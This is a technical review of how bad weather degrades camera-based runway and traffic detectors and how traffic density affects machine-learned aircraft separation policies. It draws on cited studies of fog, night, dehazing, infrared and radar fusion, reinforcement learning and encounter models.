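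The law assumes uniform air and even lighting. A runway seen against dark ground loses contrast faster than the law predicts, because airlight brightens the ground as well. WMO advises more care with MOR values in rain, snow or blowing sand than in fog.

How well a camera sees also depends on what is reducing the visibility. *Runway Visual Range Observing and Reporting* (2023), guidance from Malaysia's civil aviation authority (CAAM), gives a typical meteorological optical range (MOR) of 1 to 5 kilometres in haze and mist, and 30 to 1,000 metres in fog. Haze scatters blue light more than red, while fog affects all colours about equally. MOR is defined for the human eye, so a camera that also detects near-infrared light may do better than the reported figure suggests in haze, but not in fog.

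### Sun, night, water, snow, cloud and wind

When the sun is in or near the picture, light scattered inside the lens spreads over the image. Like airlight, this scattered light reduces contrast, but it affects near objects as much as distant ones. If it is three times as bright as the scene, contrast drops to a quarter of its original value. The camera may also shorten its exposure because the sky is bright, leaving the runway too dark.

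At night, a camera image shows rows of lights instead of the painted runway surface. Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection* that the runway keeps its shape but loses its daytime colours and textures. Bright lights can also saturate the camera, and neighbouring lights merge when seen from far away.

Rain in the air reduces contrast much as thin fog does. Drops on the lens or camera window instead bend the light passing through them, which blurs or displaces parts of the picture. They can stay on the glass after the rain stops.

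Snow can cover runway markings, and snow ploughed to the sides can shift the apparent edge of the runway. Tsapparellas, Jelev and colleagues (2024), in *A versatile real-time vision-led runway localisation system for enhanced autonomy*, warn that such hidden features can make detection inaccurate. The LARD 2.0 dataset includes only runways with "piano" markings, the white bars at the threshold. Bougacha and colleagues made those bars a condition of their ODD, so a runway with snow over its bars is outside the ODD even on a clear day.

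A wet runway can act as a mirror. A smooth film of water reflects about 70% of the light that strikes it at 3 degrees, the angle of a normal approach. The camera then records reflections of the sky or a hangar instead of the asphalt and painted markings.

Cloud tends to block a camera's view intermittently, while haze weakens it. On a 3-degree approach, an aircraft 6 kilometres out is about 330 metres above the runway, so any cloud with a lower base can interrupt the view. At 70 metres per second, the aircraft travels 350 metres during a five-second interruption. Cloud can also make image labels unreliable. The labels on Chigot and colleagues' real images are calculated automatically from the positions of the aircraft and the runway, so they put a box around the runway even when a cloud hides it. A test then counts a miss that no detector could have avoided.

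Wind turns the camera without reducing visibility. In *Vision-Language Modeling with Regularized Spatial Transformer Networks for All Weather Crosswind Landing*, Pal, Singh and colleagues (2024) rotated frames from simulated landings and used them to test a detector trained on upright images. Its AP50–95, the average precision over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, fell from 0.90 with no rotation to 0.21 at 5 degrees and 0.02 at 15 degrees. Adding a learned step that straightens the image before detection raised the score to 0.76 at 5 degrees and 0.32 at 15 degrees.

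| Condition | ODD parameters | How the aircraft can obtain them |
|---|---|---|
| Haze, mist or fog | MOR, distance to the runway | MOR from the airport's report, distance from navigation |
| Low sun | Sun's height and its bearing from the camera's axis | Exact calculation, but the strength of the glare only from the image |
| Night | Sun's angle below the horizon, setting of the runway lights | Calculation for the sun, a message from the airport for the lights |
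| Rain | Rainfall rate, share of the camera window under drops | Airport report for the rate, image or extra sensor for the window |
| Snow | Cover on the runway and around it | Latest runway report, which may be out of date |
| Wet runway | Water depth, sun position, brightness of the sky beyond | Runway report for depth, no direct measure of the reflection |
| Broken cloud | Cloud base and amount | Airport report, which describes the sky over the instrument |
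| Crosswind | Roll and yaw | Accurate measurement on board |

Visibility is one of the harder values to obtain in flight, because the detector depends on the air along its own line of sight. The Met Office's *How we measure visibility* describes the typical ground sensor, which infers MOR from the light scattered in a small volume of air close to the instrument. *MAVEN* (2026) uses a learned model to estimate long-range visibility in flight. Its estimates were right 87.92% of the time from colour images alone, and adding maps of edges and depth improved them. Because such a function is also a learned component, it needs its own ODD.

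### Why runway visual range can mislead

Runway visual range (RVR) seems a natural limit for a runway detector, because crews already use it to decide whether they may land. CAAM stresses that RVR is a calculation and not a direct observation. It combines the clarity of the air with the intensity of the runway lights and the faintest light a human eye can notice. For lights, the calculation uses Allard's law:

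E = I × exp(−βd) / d²

I is the intensity of the light and E is the illumination that reaches the eye. Suppose the meteorological optical range (MOR) in fog at night is 500 metres and the pilot notices a light when E reaches a millionth of a lux. A light of 1,000 candelas is then visible from about 1,120 metres and one of 10,000 candelas from about 1,420. The brighter light extends the pilot's visual range by about 300 metres, but it doesn't help a detector trained on daytime images to find paint and edges.

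The contrast threshold is uncertain even for people. WMO lists proposed values for the smallest contrast an eye can detect that range from 0.0077 to 0.06, or even 0.2, and aviation uses 0.05. For a black object against the sky, thresholds of 0.0077 and 0.2 correspond to visual ranges of 1.6 and 0.54 times the MOR, a threefold difference in the same air. A detector's threshold depends on its camera and training, and developers can find it only by testing.

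RVR also describes the view along the runway rather than the view down to it from the air. Suppose fog with an MOR of 300 metres lies 30 metres deep over the airport. A camera looking straight down from above the fog keeps 74% of the contrast, but one on a 3-degree slope looks through 573 metres of fog and keeps only 0.3%. CAAM calls the range along this sloping line slant visual range and notes that nobody is required to report it, because it is hard to measure. RVR assessments also cover only 50 to 2,000 metres, while the LARD 2.0 approach begins at 6,000 metres.

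### Measured losses in runway detection

The clearest result for a runway detector on real images is the drop in accuracy at night. Chigot and colleagues, some of whom work at Airbus, trained a standard detector, Faster R-CNN, on 1,000 real daytime images from 19 airports. They tested it on 200 daytime and 200 night images from eight other airports. Average precision (AP50–95) was 0.586 by day and 0.152 at night.

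Results for mixed bad conditions are harder to interpret. *YOLO-RWY* (2024) presents a detector trained only on computer-generated images from the first LARD dataset. It scored 0.760 on other generated images, 0.611 on ordinary real ones and 0.413 on a set of difficult real ones. Further training that included the ordinary real images, but none of the difficult ones, raised the last score to 0.579, so much of the loss came from the detector's unfamiliarity with real photographs rather than from the difficult conditions. Doubling the width and height of the input image, without retraining, also raised the score on the difficult set from 0.413 to 0.517, apparently because some of the runways had been too small in the picture regardless of the weather.

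*Joint airport runway segmentation and line detection* (2025) reports much smaller drops in performance for a model that marks the runway pixel by pixel. The marked area's overlap with the true runway area was 0.971 on the main dataset and between 0.951 and 0.966 at other airports and in conditions including night, smog and mountainous terrain. These overlap scores are not comparable with average precision, and "smog" is as vague an operating limit as "good weather".

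An older NASA experiment shows how unmeasured visibility can make test results hard to explain. In *Machine Vision for Airport Runway Identification*, Schubert, Moore and colleagues matched video from 19 approaches with stored reference images, without using a neural network. On a clear night at Frankfurt, the system located the aircraft with high confidence in nearly all frames. On one foggy approach elsewhere, it did so in 20% of frames. On a second foggy approach to the same runway, it had fewer reference images but was correct for more than half of the approach, often with lower confidence. The team had not measured visibility with instruments and could not identify the cause of the difference.

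### Measured losses in detecting other aircraft

*Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) measured how much detection of small drones worsens over ten steps of artificial fog. It used the detector YOLOv5m and colour video from Anti-UAV300, a dataset of drones filmed from the ground. One version trained on clear images alone and the other on equal parts clear and foggy images. The table gives the AP50–95 of both versions.

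| Fog level | Trained on clear images | Trained on clear and foggy images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.567 | 0.515 |
| 0.05 | 0.373 | 0.496 |
| 0.07 | 0.188 | 0.463 |
| 0.09 | 0.088 | 0.408 |
| 0.10 | 0.066 | 0.365 |
| 0.12 | 0.038 | 0.243 |
| 0.14 | 0.022 | 0.093 |

The detector trained on clear images lost about a third of its score in the lightest fog, and more than 90% of its total loss had occurred by the middle of the fog range. A test with only clear air and thick fog would have missed this early drop. The detector failed mostly by missing drones. Its recall fell from 0.919 in clear air to 0.382 at fog level 0.07, but its correct detections were still located as accurately as before, with an average IoU of about 0.75. A pilot might not notice this failure, because a screen without alerts looks the same whether the sky is empty or the detector has stopped working.

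The fog levels do not correspond to distances in metres. The artificial fog was thickest at the centre of the picture, whatever the real distance of the drone. When Levy Birkental and colleagues spread the fog evenly, the detector trained on clear images scored 0.492 at the lightest level and 0.114 at the heaviest. The early drop remained, but its size depended on the fog model. Because the fog did not vary with the drone's distance, their finding that it harmed detection of small drones no more than that of large ones is also weaker. In real air, a drone that looks small is usually farther away, with more fog in front of it.

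They also compared fog with the rain and blur in an earlier benchmark by Munir and colleagues, which used the same type of detector. At the easier IoU threshold of 0.5, the heaviest fog cut average precision from 0.956 to 0.048. In the earlier benchmark, it fell from the same starting value to 0.479 in torrential rain and 0.219 with heavy motion blur. Because the two tests used different images and had no common scale for severity, these results don't establish that fog is worse than rain in general.

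A pilot needs to know how far away the detector will find another aircraft in haze, and the contrast law gives a rough answer. Suppose a detector finds a light aircraft at 5 kilometres in clear air, where the number of pixels sets the limit, and that the aircraft's contrast against the sky is 0.5 at close range and the detector needs 0.1. Haze then limits the range to MOR × ln(0.5/0.1)/3, or about 0.54 times the MOR. Above 9 kilometres of visibility, haze doesn't reduce the detection range. In 5 kilometres of visibility, a common legal minimum for visual flight at low altitude, the range falls to 2.7 kilometres. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 120 knots each would then have 22 seconds before they meet, instead of 40.

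Real ranges may be shorter. WMO recommends judging visibility by objects at least half a degree across, because smaller ones disappear at shorter distances. A light aircraft with an 11-metre wingspan spans less than half a degree beyond about 1.3 kilometres.

### Digital-tower cameras

In a digital tower, controllers watch the airport on screens fed by cameras on a mast, and software can mark aircraft and vehicles in the picture. The contrast law applies here too, but the cameras look almost horizontally, close to the ground, where fog often lies. With an MOR of 1,000 metres, an aircraft taxiing 500 metres from the mast keeps 22% of its contrast, while one at the end of the runway, 2 kilometres away, keeps 0.25%. The ODD for a tower's detector could therefore set a separate visibility limit for each part of the airport.

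Unlike a camera on an aircraft, a fixed camera can measure visibility from its own picture. Human observers estimate MOR from dark objects on the horizon at known distances, and WMO asks each weather station to keep a plan of suitable objects. A tower camera can use masts and treelines in the same way, comparing their current contrast with that on a clear day. The losses measured on approach images and drone videos do not transfer to these cameras, whose background stays the same from day to day. An operator needs scores from its own site, sorted by distance and measured MOR.

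### Training on bad weather

A remedy widens the domain if the component meets its required score in more conditions than before and still meets it in the old ones. Whether Levy Birkental and colleagues' fog training does this depends on the required score. If the requirement is 0.40, the clear-trained detector fails even in the lightest fog, while the fog-trained one passes up to fog level 0.09. If the requirement is 0.55, the clear-trained detector passes in clear air, but the fog-trained one passes nowhere because the mixed training lowered its clear-air score by 0.052.

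The fog-trained detector still fails, but in thicker fog. Its scores at fog levels 0.10 and 0.14 are about the same as the other detector's at 0.05 and 0.09, respectively.

To improve performance on night landings, Chigot and colleagues added flight simulator images, half of them night scenes, to their real daytime training images. The score on real night images rose from 0.152 to between 0.420 and 0.438, depending on how they mixed the two. Daytime scores also rose, from 0.586 to as much as 0.675. Night scores remained far below daytime scores, and a requirement of 0.50 would still exclude night. It is unclear how much of the gain came from the night scenes, because the team did not report night scores for detectors trained on simulated daytime images only.

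### Restoring the image

Image restoration, or dehazing, is meant to remove the fog from the picture before the detector receives it. In the usual model, each pixel of the foggy image is I = J·t + A·(1 − t), where J is the clear scene, A is the brightness of the airlight and t = exp(−βd) is the share of light that gets through. Solving for the clear scene gives J = A + (I − A)/t. Dividing by t also amplifies the camera's noise. With 3,000 metres of visibility, the noise grows by a factor of 4.5 for a runway at 1,500 metres and about 400 for one at 6,000. Restoration can strengthen a weak signal, but it cannot recover one that the camera never recorded, and a learned method may fill the gap with plausible detail instead.

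*A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (Pouladi, Ahsani and colleagues, 2026) compared four restoration methods and applied the best, DehazeFormer, before detection with three sizes of YOLO11. The score for tracking drones in video was 1 minus the number of misses, false alarms and identity mix-ups per true position, so a perfect score is 1 and a score below 0 means more errors than true positions.

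In one video with moderate fog, restoration raised the score of the smallest detector trained on clear images from 0.265 to 0.988, but in the thickest fog the score rose only from 0 to 0.277. The largest clear-trained detector also scored 0 in the thickest fog, and restoration lowered its score to −0.578. Misses alone cannot take the score below 0, so the restored picture must have produced many false alarms or mix-ups. Restoration also harmed the middle-sized detector, half of whose training images were foggy, cutting its score in the thickest fog from 0.578 to 0.108. These scores come from a single video, so they don't establish how often restoration helps or harms. Across their experiments, Pouladi and colleagues found restoration most useful for clear-trained detectors and fog training the more reliable remedy.

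One suggestion is to use the estimated visibility to choose the detector or decide whether to switch on image restoration. This would avoid some of the harm, but an error in the estimate could make the system apply the wrong processing.

Restoring images for the pilot's display carries a further risk. Pal and colleagues, from the avionics maker Honeywell, trained a network to turn bad-weather landing images into clear-day ones for both the crew and the detector. Pilots now abandon a landing if they cannot see the runway by a set height. If a network draws a clear runway from an image that contains almost no trace of one, the crew loses that warning. The tests used simulated landings at one airport, Atlanta, so they can't show how often this would happen.

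### Adding infrared or radar

Infrared cameras help most when visible light is poor. A thermal camera registers the heat that objects give off, so it works in the dark. Shi, Yang and colleagues, in *Multimodal sensor image enhancement for runway detection under low visibility*, use infrared images to improve visible-light images before detection. Processing speed no longer seems to be an obstacle, since *Real time runway detection using dual modal fusion* (2025) describes a network that combines infrared and visible-light images at 155 frames per second on one graphics processor.

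Infrared extends the ODD into darkness, but it may barely change the fog limit. Fog droplets weaken near-infrared light about as much as visible light, and dense fog also weakens the longer waves that thermal cameras use. Levy Birkental and colleagues cite the drone sightings that closed London's Gatwick Airport for 36 hours, when fog and light rain reportedly made both visible and thermal cameras much less effective. NASA's tests included short-wave infrared video, but Schubert and colleagues still concluded that poor weather ruled out their system as the only backup for navigation.

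Radar waves pass through fog with little loss because they are much longer than the droplets are wide. In *RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs* (2026), researchers threw balls at a small drone in light, darkness and smoke. The camera lost the ball in darkness and smoke, but the radar still found it. Smoke shifted the position measured by the radar by at most 0.17 metres horizontally and 0.23 metres vertically, less than the radar's normal error. However, the smallest ball, which was not metal, triggered the avoidance manoeuvre on only 70% of throws in smoke. The distances were just a few metres, so the result supports the principle but does not establish a detection range for aircraft.

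Radar is limited by the target's size and material rather than by visibility. It also provides less detail than a camera, and Pal and colleagues note that radar images do not resolve a runway's markings and numbers. For traffic detection, a camera and a radar together cover a wider domain than either alone, because the radar can detect a metal aircraft in fog and the camera can detect a fibreglass glider in clear air. Both may miss a fibreglass glider in fog, so the ODD of the combined detector has to limit visibility and target type jointly.

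## How traffic density changes the task of separating aircraft

Dense traffic makes aircraft harder to separate because more pairs come into conflict, less free airspace remains for resolving each conflict, and more of the neighbouring aircraft are manoeuvring at the same time. This affects both conflict resolution, which works minutes ahead to keep the required separation, and collision avoidance, which acts in the last minute or so. Unlike fog, which weakens a camera's input, dense traffic usually leaves the position and speed data for each aircraft as accurate as before.

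### Measuring density

The simplest measure of traffic density is the number of aircraft in a sector at one moment. According to *Predictive Sectorization and Bayesian Optimized Consensus for Admission Control* (2026), a controller typically handles 8 to 12 aircraft, and sometimes more than 18 at peak times. To compare sectors of different sizes, researchers divide the count by the sector's area or volume. Ten aircraft on one flight level in an area of 100 by 100 nautical miles have a density of 0.001 aircraft per square nautical mile.

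Drones may fly much closer together than airliners, so density is a poor basis for comparing them. A fairer measure is the share of the area covered by circles around each aircraft, with the required separation as the radius. A circle with a 5-mile radius covers 78.5 square miles, so in an area of 10,000 square miles, ten airliners take up 7.9% and twenty take up 15.7%, ignoring overlaps.

Complexity measures also include how the aircraft are moving. The best known, dynamic density, combines the aircraft count with weighted factors such as heading changes, climbs and descents, speed differences and the number of close pairs. Kendall and Clarke (2026), in *An Analytical Methodology for Quantifying Airspace Conflict Rate and Complexity*, note that the weights are subjective and the factors are correlated. A busy sector usually has more climbing aircraft too, so it is hard to tell which of the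 two made the work harder. Kendall and Clarke report better predictions from pairwise dynamic workload, a measure that depends on the distance between each pair of aircraft and how fast that distance is changing.

### How conflicts multiply

A simple formula shows how quickly conflicts increase with the number of aircraft. Suppose N aircraft fly on one level in an area A, in random directions, and nobody intervenes. Seen from one aircraft, another moves past at the relative speed v_rel. The two lose separation if the distance between them falls below r. In an hour, a circle of radius r around the moving aircraft sweeps a strip 2r wide and v_rel long. The first aircraft is equally likely to be anywhere in the area, so the expected number of conflicts for this pair is 2r·v_rel/A per hour. There are ½N(N−1) pairs, which gives:

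conflicts per hour = ½N(N − 1) × 2r × v_rel / A

Two aircraft flying at speed v on headings that differ by an angle θ have a relative speed of 2v·sin(θ/2). Averaged over all angles, this is 4v/π, or about 573 knots for aircraft flying at 450 knots. With 5-mile separation in the 100-by-100-mile area, each pair has 10 × 573/10,000 = 0.573 conflicts an hour. Ten aircraft form 45 pairs and have about 26 conflicts an hour, while twenty form 190 pairs and have about 109.

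Doubling the traffic quadruples the number of conflicts and doubles the number per aircraft, from about 5 to 11 an hour. The number of possible groups of three aircraft grows faster, from 120 to 1,140. Dense traffic therefore contains a larger share of situations in which three aircraft get in one another's way, and a policy trained in light traffic may have had few examples of them. This is a distribution shift even if every aircraft flies as it did before.

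Real traffic is not random. If the ten aircraft all flew in the same direction and their speeds differed by an average of 20 knots, the formula would give 0.9 conflicts an hour instead of 26. If they flew in random directions but were split evenly between two levels, the pairs would fall from 45 to 20 and the conflicts from 26 to about 11 an hour. The formula shows how conflicts grow with traffic, but it cannot forecast the number in a particular sector.

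Kendall and Clarke use the spacing within each stream of traffic and the angles at which streams merge or cross to calculate upper bounds on losses of separation on fixed routes. In simulations, their approximation for streams from different origins overestimated the probability of a loss by up to about 24%. When they applied the method to hexagonal blocks of airspace with different route layouts, an intermediate amount of routing freedom worked better than very restricted or very dispersed traffic. Adding routes can therefore make separation easier up to a point and then harder.

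### Why learned policies break down

Most machine learning functions for separating aircraft are trained with reinforcement learning. The learning program, or agent, controls aircraft in a simulator and receives rewards for good results and penalties for events such as losses of separation. Over many simulated flights, it develops a policy, a rule that selects an action for each situation.

An ordinary neural network needs an input of fixed length, but the number of nearby aircraft keeps changing. Aziz and Wei (2026), in *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces*, explain that early systems reserved input slots for a maximum number of aircraft and filled the unused ones with padding. A network with ten slots cannot include an eleventh aircraft. Other designs limit the input to the few neighbours that seem most urgent.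 Groot, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra (2023), in *Using Relative State Transformer Models for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, warn that this selection builds human bias into the input. A policy given only three neighbours might turn away from the third and towards a fourth that is missing from its input.

Resolving one conflict can also create another. In the example area, the chance that at least one aircraft besides the conflicting pair is within 10 miles of a given aircraft is about 23% with ten aircraft and 44% with twenty. A turn that is safe in light traffic is therefore more likely to lead towards another aircraft in dense traffic. If the training penalty covers only actual losses of separation, training does little to favour a small turn that leaves other aircraft undisturbed.

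When several agents train together, each faces traffic whose behaviour keeps changing, so an action that worked earlier may stop working. *Determining Optimal Conflict Avoidance Manoeuvres At High Densities With Reinforcement Learning* addresses this by keeping a conventional geometric method and letting the learned policy adjust its settings. In *Distributed Conflict Resolution at High Traffic Densities with Reinforcement Learning*, Ribeiro, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra report that hand-written geometric methods, which work well at moderate densities, also perform worse at high ones because the combined reactions of neighbouring aircraft become unpredictable.

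Changing the software on nearby aircraft can affect a learned policy's performance even after training has ended. *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026) tested two drone fleets whose policies were trained separately. In nearly every category, two fleets with learned policies had fewer near collisions than two with rule-based policies. Pairing a learned policy with a rule-based one was safer still, but less efficient. An operational design domain (ODD) for such a policy may therefore have to specify the separation methods other aircraft use as well as the number of aircraft.

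### Accepting any number of aircraft

Attention is one way to remove the fixed limit on neighbours. The network turns the data for each neighbour j into a list of numbers hⱼ and gives the neighbour a relevance score sⱼ. It then calculates a weighted average:

wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σ exp(sₖ),  summary = Σ wⱼhⱼ

The attention weights add up to 1, and the weighted summary of neighbouring aircraft has the same length for two neighbours as for fifty. The rest of the network can therefore always use the same input size, as *Improving Autonomous Separation Assurance through Distributed Reinforcement Learning with Attention Networks* (2023) describes. Brittain, Yang and Wei (2020), in *A Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Separation Assurance*, had already used attention to handle a varying number of aircraft. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, apply attention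 among all the aircraft, so the data for each neighbour can also reflect what the others are doing.

Graph networks treat aircraft as points joined by links. The network repeatedly combines each aircraft's data with data from the aircraft linked to it. After two rounds, information about an aircraft can reach its neighbour's neighbour, so a policy can account for traffic beyond the sensor range of the aircraft it controls. The same calculation works for any number of aircraft.

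Neither design guarantees good decisions when there are more aircraft than in training. Suppose an attention network gives one threatening neighbour a score of 3 and all the others 0. With five neighbours including the threat, the threat has 83% of the weight. With twenty, its share falls to 51%, although its position and speed are the same. The later stages of the network receive a summary unlike those they were trained on. Training in dense traffic can correct this, for example by raising the scores of threats, but training with only five neighbours does little to raise them further.

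In an early experiment, *An Autonomous Free Airspace En-route Controller using Deep Reinforcement Learning Techniques* (2020) trained two graph networks with at most 10 aircraft and tested them in traffic that averaged 11 but peaked at 25. Both could accept the extra traffic, but while the network with attention kept aircraft safely apart, the one with graph convolution, which combines neighbours without learned relevance scores, allowed crashes. Conflicts occurred when there were more aircraft than normal.

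### Training at one density and testing at another

Groot, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra (2024) test this problem most directly in *Analysis of the impact of traffic density on training*. They used BlueSky, an open-source air traffic simulator, to fly drones in 16 layers, each 50 feet deep. Learned policies controlled the drones climbing or descending through the layers. The climbing and descending drones had to stay at least 50 metres horizontally from cruising drones in the same layer, which flew straight without reacting. The policies' input covered three neighbouring drones. The baseline was a geometric method that makes the smallest velocity change needed to resolve a conflict.

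In the first experiment, Groot and colleagues trained and tested a separate policy at each density. The table gives losses of separation per 1,000 climbs or descents.

| Drones per square nautical mile | Geometric method | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.6 | 5.0 |
| 50 | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| 100 | 7.7 | 6.4 |
| 150 | 12.3 | 12.0 |
| 200 | 18.2 | 20.4 |
| 300 | 35.0 | 24.5 |

The learned policy did worse than the geometric method in light traffic and better in the densest traffic, but it did not improve steadily relative to that method as density rose, and was 12% worse at a traffic level of 200. It also caused more conflicts, which Groot and colleagues attribute to larger manoeuvres that the reward did not discourage.

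Policies were then tested at densities other than those used in training. A policy trained at 25 drones per square mile performed poorly in dense traffic. It had apparently learned to slow its climb and wait for a gap, which works when the layers are nearly empty. A policy trained at 2,000 drones per square mile did better at almost every density than policies trained at that density. It performed about as well as a policy trained at 300 when tested at densities up to 150, and better at higher densities.

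This is probably because losses of separation are rare in light traffic, so most of the training data there contain nothing about how to avoid them. Very dense traffic produces more conflicts, and more varied ones. If the drones spread evenly across the layers, their 50-metre circles cover about 0.4% of each layer at a density of 25, 4.3% at 300 and 29% at 2,000. By this measure, even the densest test was less crowded than the earlier example with ten airliners, while the densest training was far more crowded.

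Training beyond the expected density is an example of EASA's exception that allows the ODD to cover a wider range than the operational domain. But the policy trained at 2,000 performed only about as well as the geometric method at densities of 25 and 50, and its losses of separation there were more severe than in denser traffic. Groot and colleagues suggest that such policies may have a minimum density as well as a maximum, which an ODD that specifies only a maximum number of aircraft would not include.

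The cruising drones never reacted, so the experiment provides little evidence about neighbours that change their behaviour. Traffic was also spread evenly, whereas real traffic would have dense spots. One compromise is to raise the density in steps during training, as *Diffusion-RL Based Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Method* (2025) proposes, rather than start with extreme traffic. Training on more varied traffic at a given density also seems to help. In *Integrated Noise and Safety Management in UAM* (2025), the gap between results on familiar and unfamiliar traffic narrowed as the number of training scenarios increased.

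### Results from 2026

Aziz and Wei also used BlueSky. They trained policies with 1 to 20 aircraft on two routes that crossed at varying angles in a circular area with a radius of about 30 nautical miles. The policies could only change speed, in steps of 5 knots, but the simulated aircraft could hover. The table shows the average time in loss of separation per test run, in seconds, for their best design, a one-layer transformer. The time is added up over all pairs of aircraft closer than 5 nautical miles.

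| Route layout | Light traffic | Medium traffic | Heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two crossing routes, as in training | 119 | 1,120 | 4,060 |
| Three routes merging | 0.5 | 13 | 79 |
| A merge followed by a crossing | 0 | 37 | 215 |
| Random routes with a turning point | 224 | 1,480 | 3,626 |

In the first three layouts, light traffic means up to 5 aircraft at once, medium means 6 to 10, and heavy means at least 11. On the random routes, light means up to 3, medium means 4 to 6, and heavy means at least 7. The results show that performance can vary greatly inside the declared range, but they don't test transfer to higher densities, because all these numbers are within the training range. Some increase is unavoidable as traffic grows, because five aircraft form 10 pairs and fifteen form 105.

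The route layout mattered as much as the number of aircraft. With at least 11 aircraft, those controlled by the same design spent about 50 times as long in loss of separation on the two crossing routes as on the three merging ones. On random routes, 7 to 10 aircraft caused nearly as much trouble as 11 to 20 did on the training layout. Aziz and Wei think the random routes were harder because the design could only change aircraft speeds. An aircraft limit based on the merging routes would be much too high for the crossing or random routes.

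The comparison design, which used attention without a transformer, could accept as many aircraft. In heavy traffic on the training layout, it averaged 11,727 seconds in loss of separation and 0.337 near collisions per run, while the one-layer transformer had none. Aziz and Wei did not include a rule-based method, so their results cannot show at what density machine learning becomes worthwhile.

Two studies of air taxi corridors tested systems with more aircraft than they were trained with. In *Decentralized Coordination of Autonomous Traffic Through Advanced Air Mobility Corridors*, Aloor and Balakrishnan (2026) trained a graph network with 3 aircraft and tested it with 3, 5 and 10 in their own simulation. They ran 100 episodes of up to 150 seconds for each case. The corridors were 600 metres wide and the required separation was 300 metres. The aircraft never collided, but another system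 would have had to intervene to restore separation less than 8% of the time in light and medium traffic, and about 17% of the time (about ten minutes in every hour) with heavy traffic in a corridor that split in two.

A follow-up study, *Decentralized Autonomous Traffic Management through Corridor Networks* (Aloor, Govada and Balakrishnan, 2026), took a policy trained in one corridor and used it unchanged in networks with 10 to 40 aircraft. The researchers revised the input so that it no longer depended on the corridor's compass direction, and gradually strengthened the penalties for losing separation. Interventions were necessary less than 5% of the time, even in congested networks. They intend the policy to organise traffic flow while an independent safety function prevents imminent losses of separation.

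These results are encouraging for transfer, but corridors make it much easier to keep aircraft apart. Aircraft in a corridor fly in roughly the same direction, so their relative speeds are low and their conflicts are similar. A policy that can manage 40 aircraft in corridors may still fail with far fewer on crossing routes. Aloor and colleagues also assumed that every aircraft receives timely and accurate positions for its neighbours.

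### Project Bluebird

Project Bluebird tests agents on tasks closer to a controller's job. It is a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, which provides Britain's en route air traffic control. Its simulator is a digital twin, a detailed software copy of real airspace and traffic. The simulator also reproduces the fictional sector NATS uses to train new controllers.

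The rule-based and optimisation-based agents mentioned earlier each took the final simulator exam of the basic training course. Carvell and colleagues had instructors grade three 30-minute runs per agent. Both agents failed in January 2025. In August, after revisions, the rule-based agent passed every assessed area except safety.

Both agents maintained the required separation throughout. The assessors still marked safety as unsatisfactory because the agents did not always ensure separation, which requires that aircraft would stay apart even if no further instruction followed. For the revised rule-based agent, they noted six such failures and one unsafe clearance. Counting only losses of separation would have missed these problems. The difference between maintaining and ensuring separation should matter more in dense traffic, where a controller has less time to return to each pair of aircraft.

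Limited computing time was another problem. In CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI*, Richard Cannon of NATS says that the team had to shorten one agent's planning horizon so it could keep up with the exam in real time, and that the agent then sometimes struggled with long-term planning. More aircraft create more possible interactions to check, so an agent that plans well in light traffic could run out of time in heavy traffic. A density limit should therefore be tested on the computer that will run the tool in service.

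Bluebird's learned agents are at an earlier stage. In *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, De Ath and colleagues (2026) trained policies to keep two aircraft 5 nautical miles apart. A policy with five possible actions lost separation once in 100 test runs, and one with 37 did so nine times. Each network took as input ten numbers describing exactly two aircraft, so it could not accept a third.

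None of these Bluebird tests compares results at different traffic densities. But the exam framework includes an objective for coping with varying traffic levels, and the practice exercises get harder as they go on. If the project also reported scores by number of aircraft, it could compare performance across densities, with human trainees as a baseline.

### Encounter models for collision avoidance

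Near collisions are too rare to provide enough flight data for testing collision avoidance. Testers instead simulate large numbers of them with an encounter model, a statistical model of how aircraft behave when they come close. *Applicability and Surrogacy of Uncorrelated Airspace Encounter Models at Low Altitudes* (2021) reports that such simulations have supported certification for decades, including the certification of an update to the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) on airliners.

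Developers build an encounter model from recorded flights. The data often include hundreds of thousands of flight hours, according to *Benchmarking the Processing of Aircraft Tracks with Triples Mode and Self-Scheduling* (2021). The survey *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) describes a common design with two Bayesian networks, which are sets of variables linked by probabilities. One network supplies the starting conditions, such as altitude, speed, climb rate and turn rate. The other determines how they change from one moment to the next. Testers draw many encounters from the model and simulate each one with and without the avoidance system. If 1,000 encounters end in a near collision without the system and 50 with it, the system has cut the risk by 95% for that mix of encounters.

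The two main types of model are correlated and uncorrelated. Correlated models cover aircraft that carry transponders and are in contact with air traffic control, so a controller's instructions may affect both aircraft. In uncorrelated models, the aircraft fly independently until they notice each other. The choice depends on both the traffic and the function being tested. *Method to Characterize Potential UAS Encounters Using Open Source Data* (2019) notes that encounters close enough to trigger collision avoidance may not suit tests of a system meant to keep aircraft well apart.

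Encounters with drones differ from encounters between aeroplanes. An aeroplane in a standard turn takes 30 seconds to turn through 90 degrees, whereas a quadcopter can stop in mid-air and leave in any direction. A model fitted to aeroplanes will almost never generate the quadcopter's movement, so a test with millions of encounters could still leave it out. Many older models also do not represent how crewed aircraft behave where drones are likely to fly, as *Processing of Crowdsourced Observations of Aircraft in a High Performance Computing Environment* (2020) notes.

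Researchers have since built models for small drones, air taxis, air ambulance helicopters and other aircraft. Where no suitable model exists, testers can use one for a similar aircraft, provided they check how similar the two aircraft are. According to the survey, there may be too little data to build accurate models of new aircraft types. Simulated flights can supply the missing data, but they reproduce the designer's expectations about how the aircraft will fly.

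Normal traffic in air taxi corridors could set off collision avoidance systems. Aloor and Balakrishnan's separation of 300 metres is less than the 0.2 nautical miles (370 metres) at which TCAS can issue a climb or descent command at low altitude. Testers would have to include normal corridor flights as well as dangerous encounters to find out how often the avoidance system disrupts traffic that is already safe.

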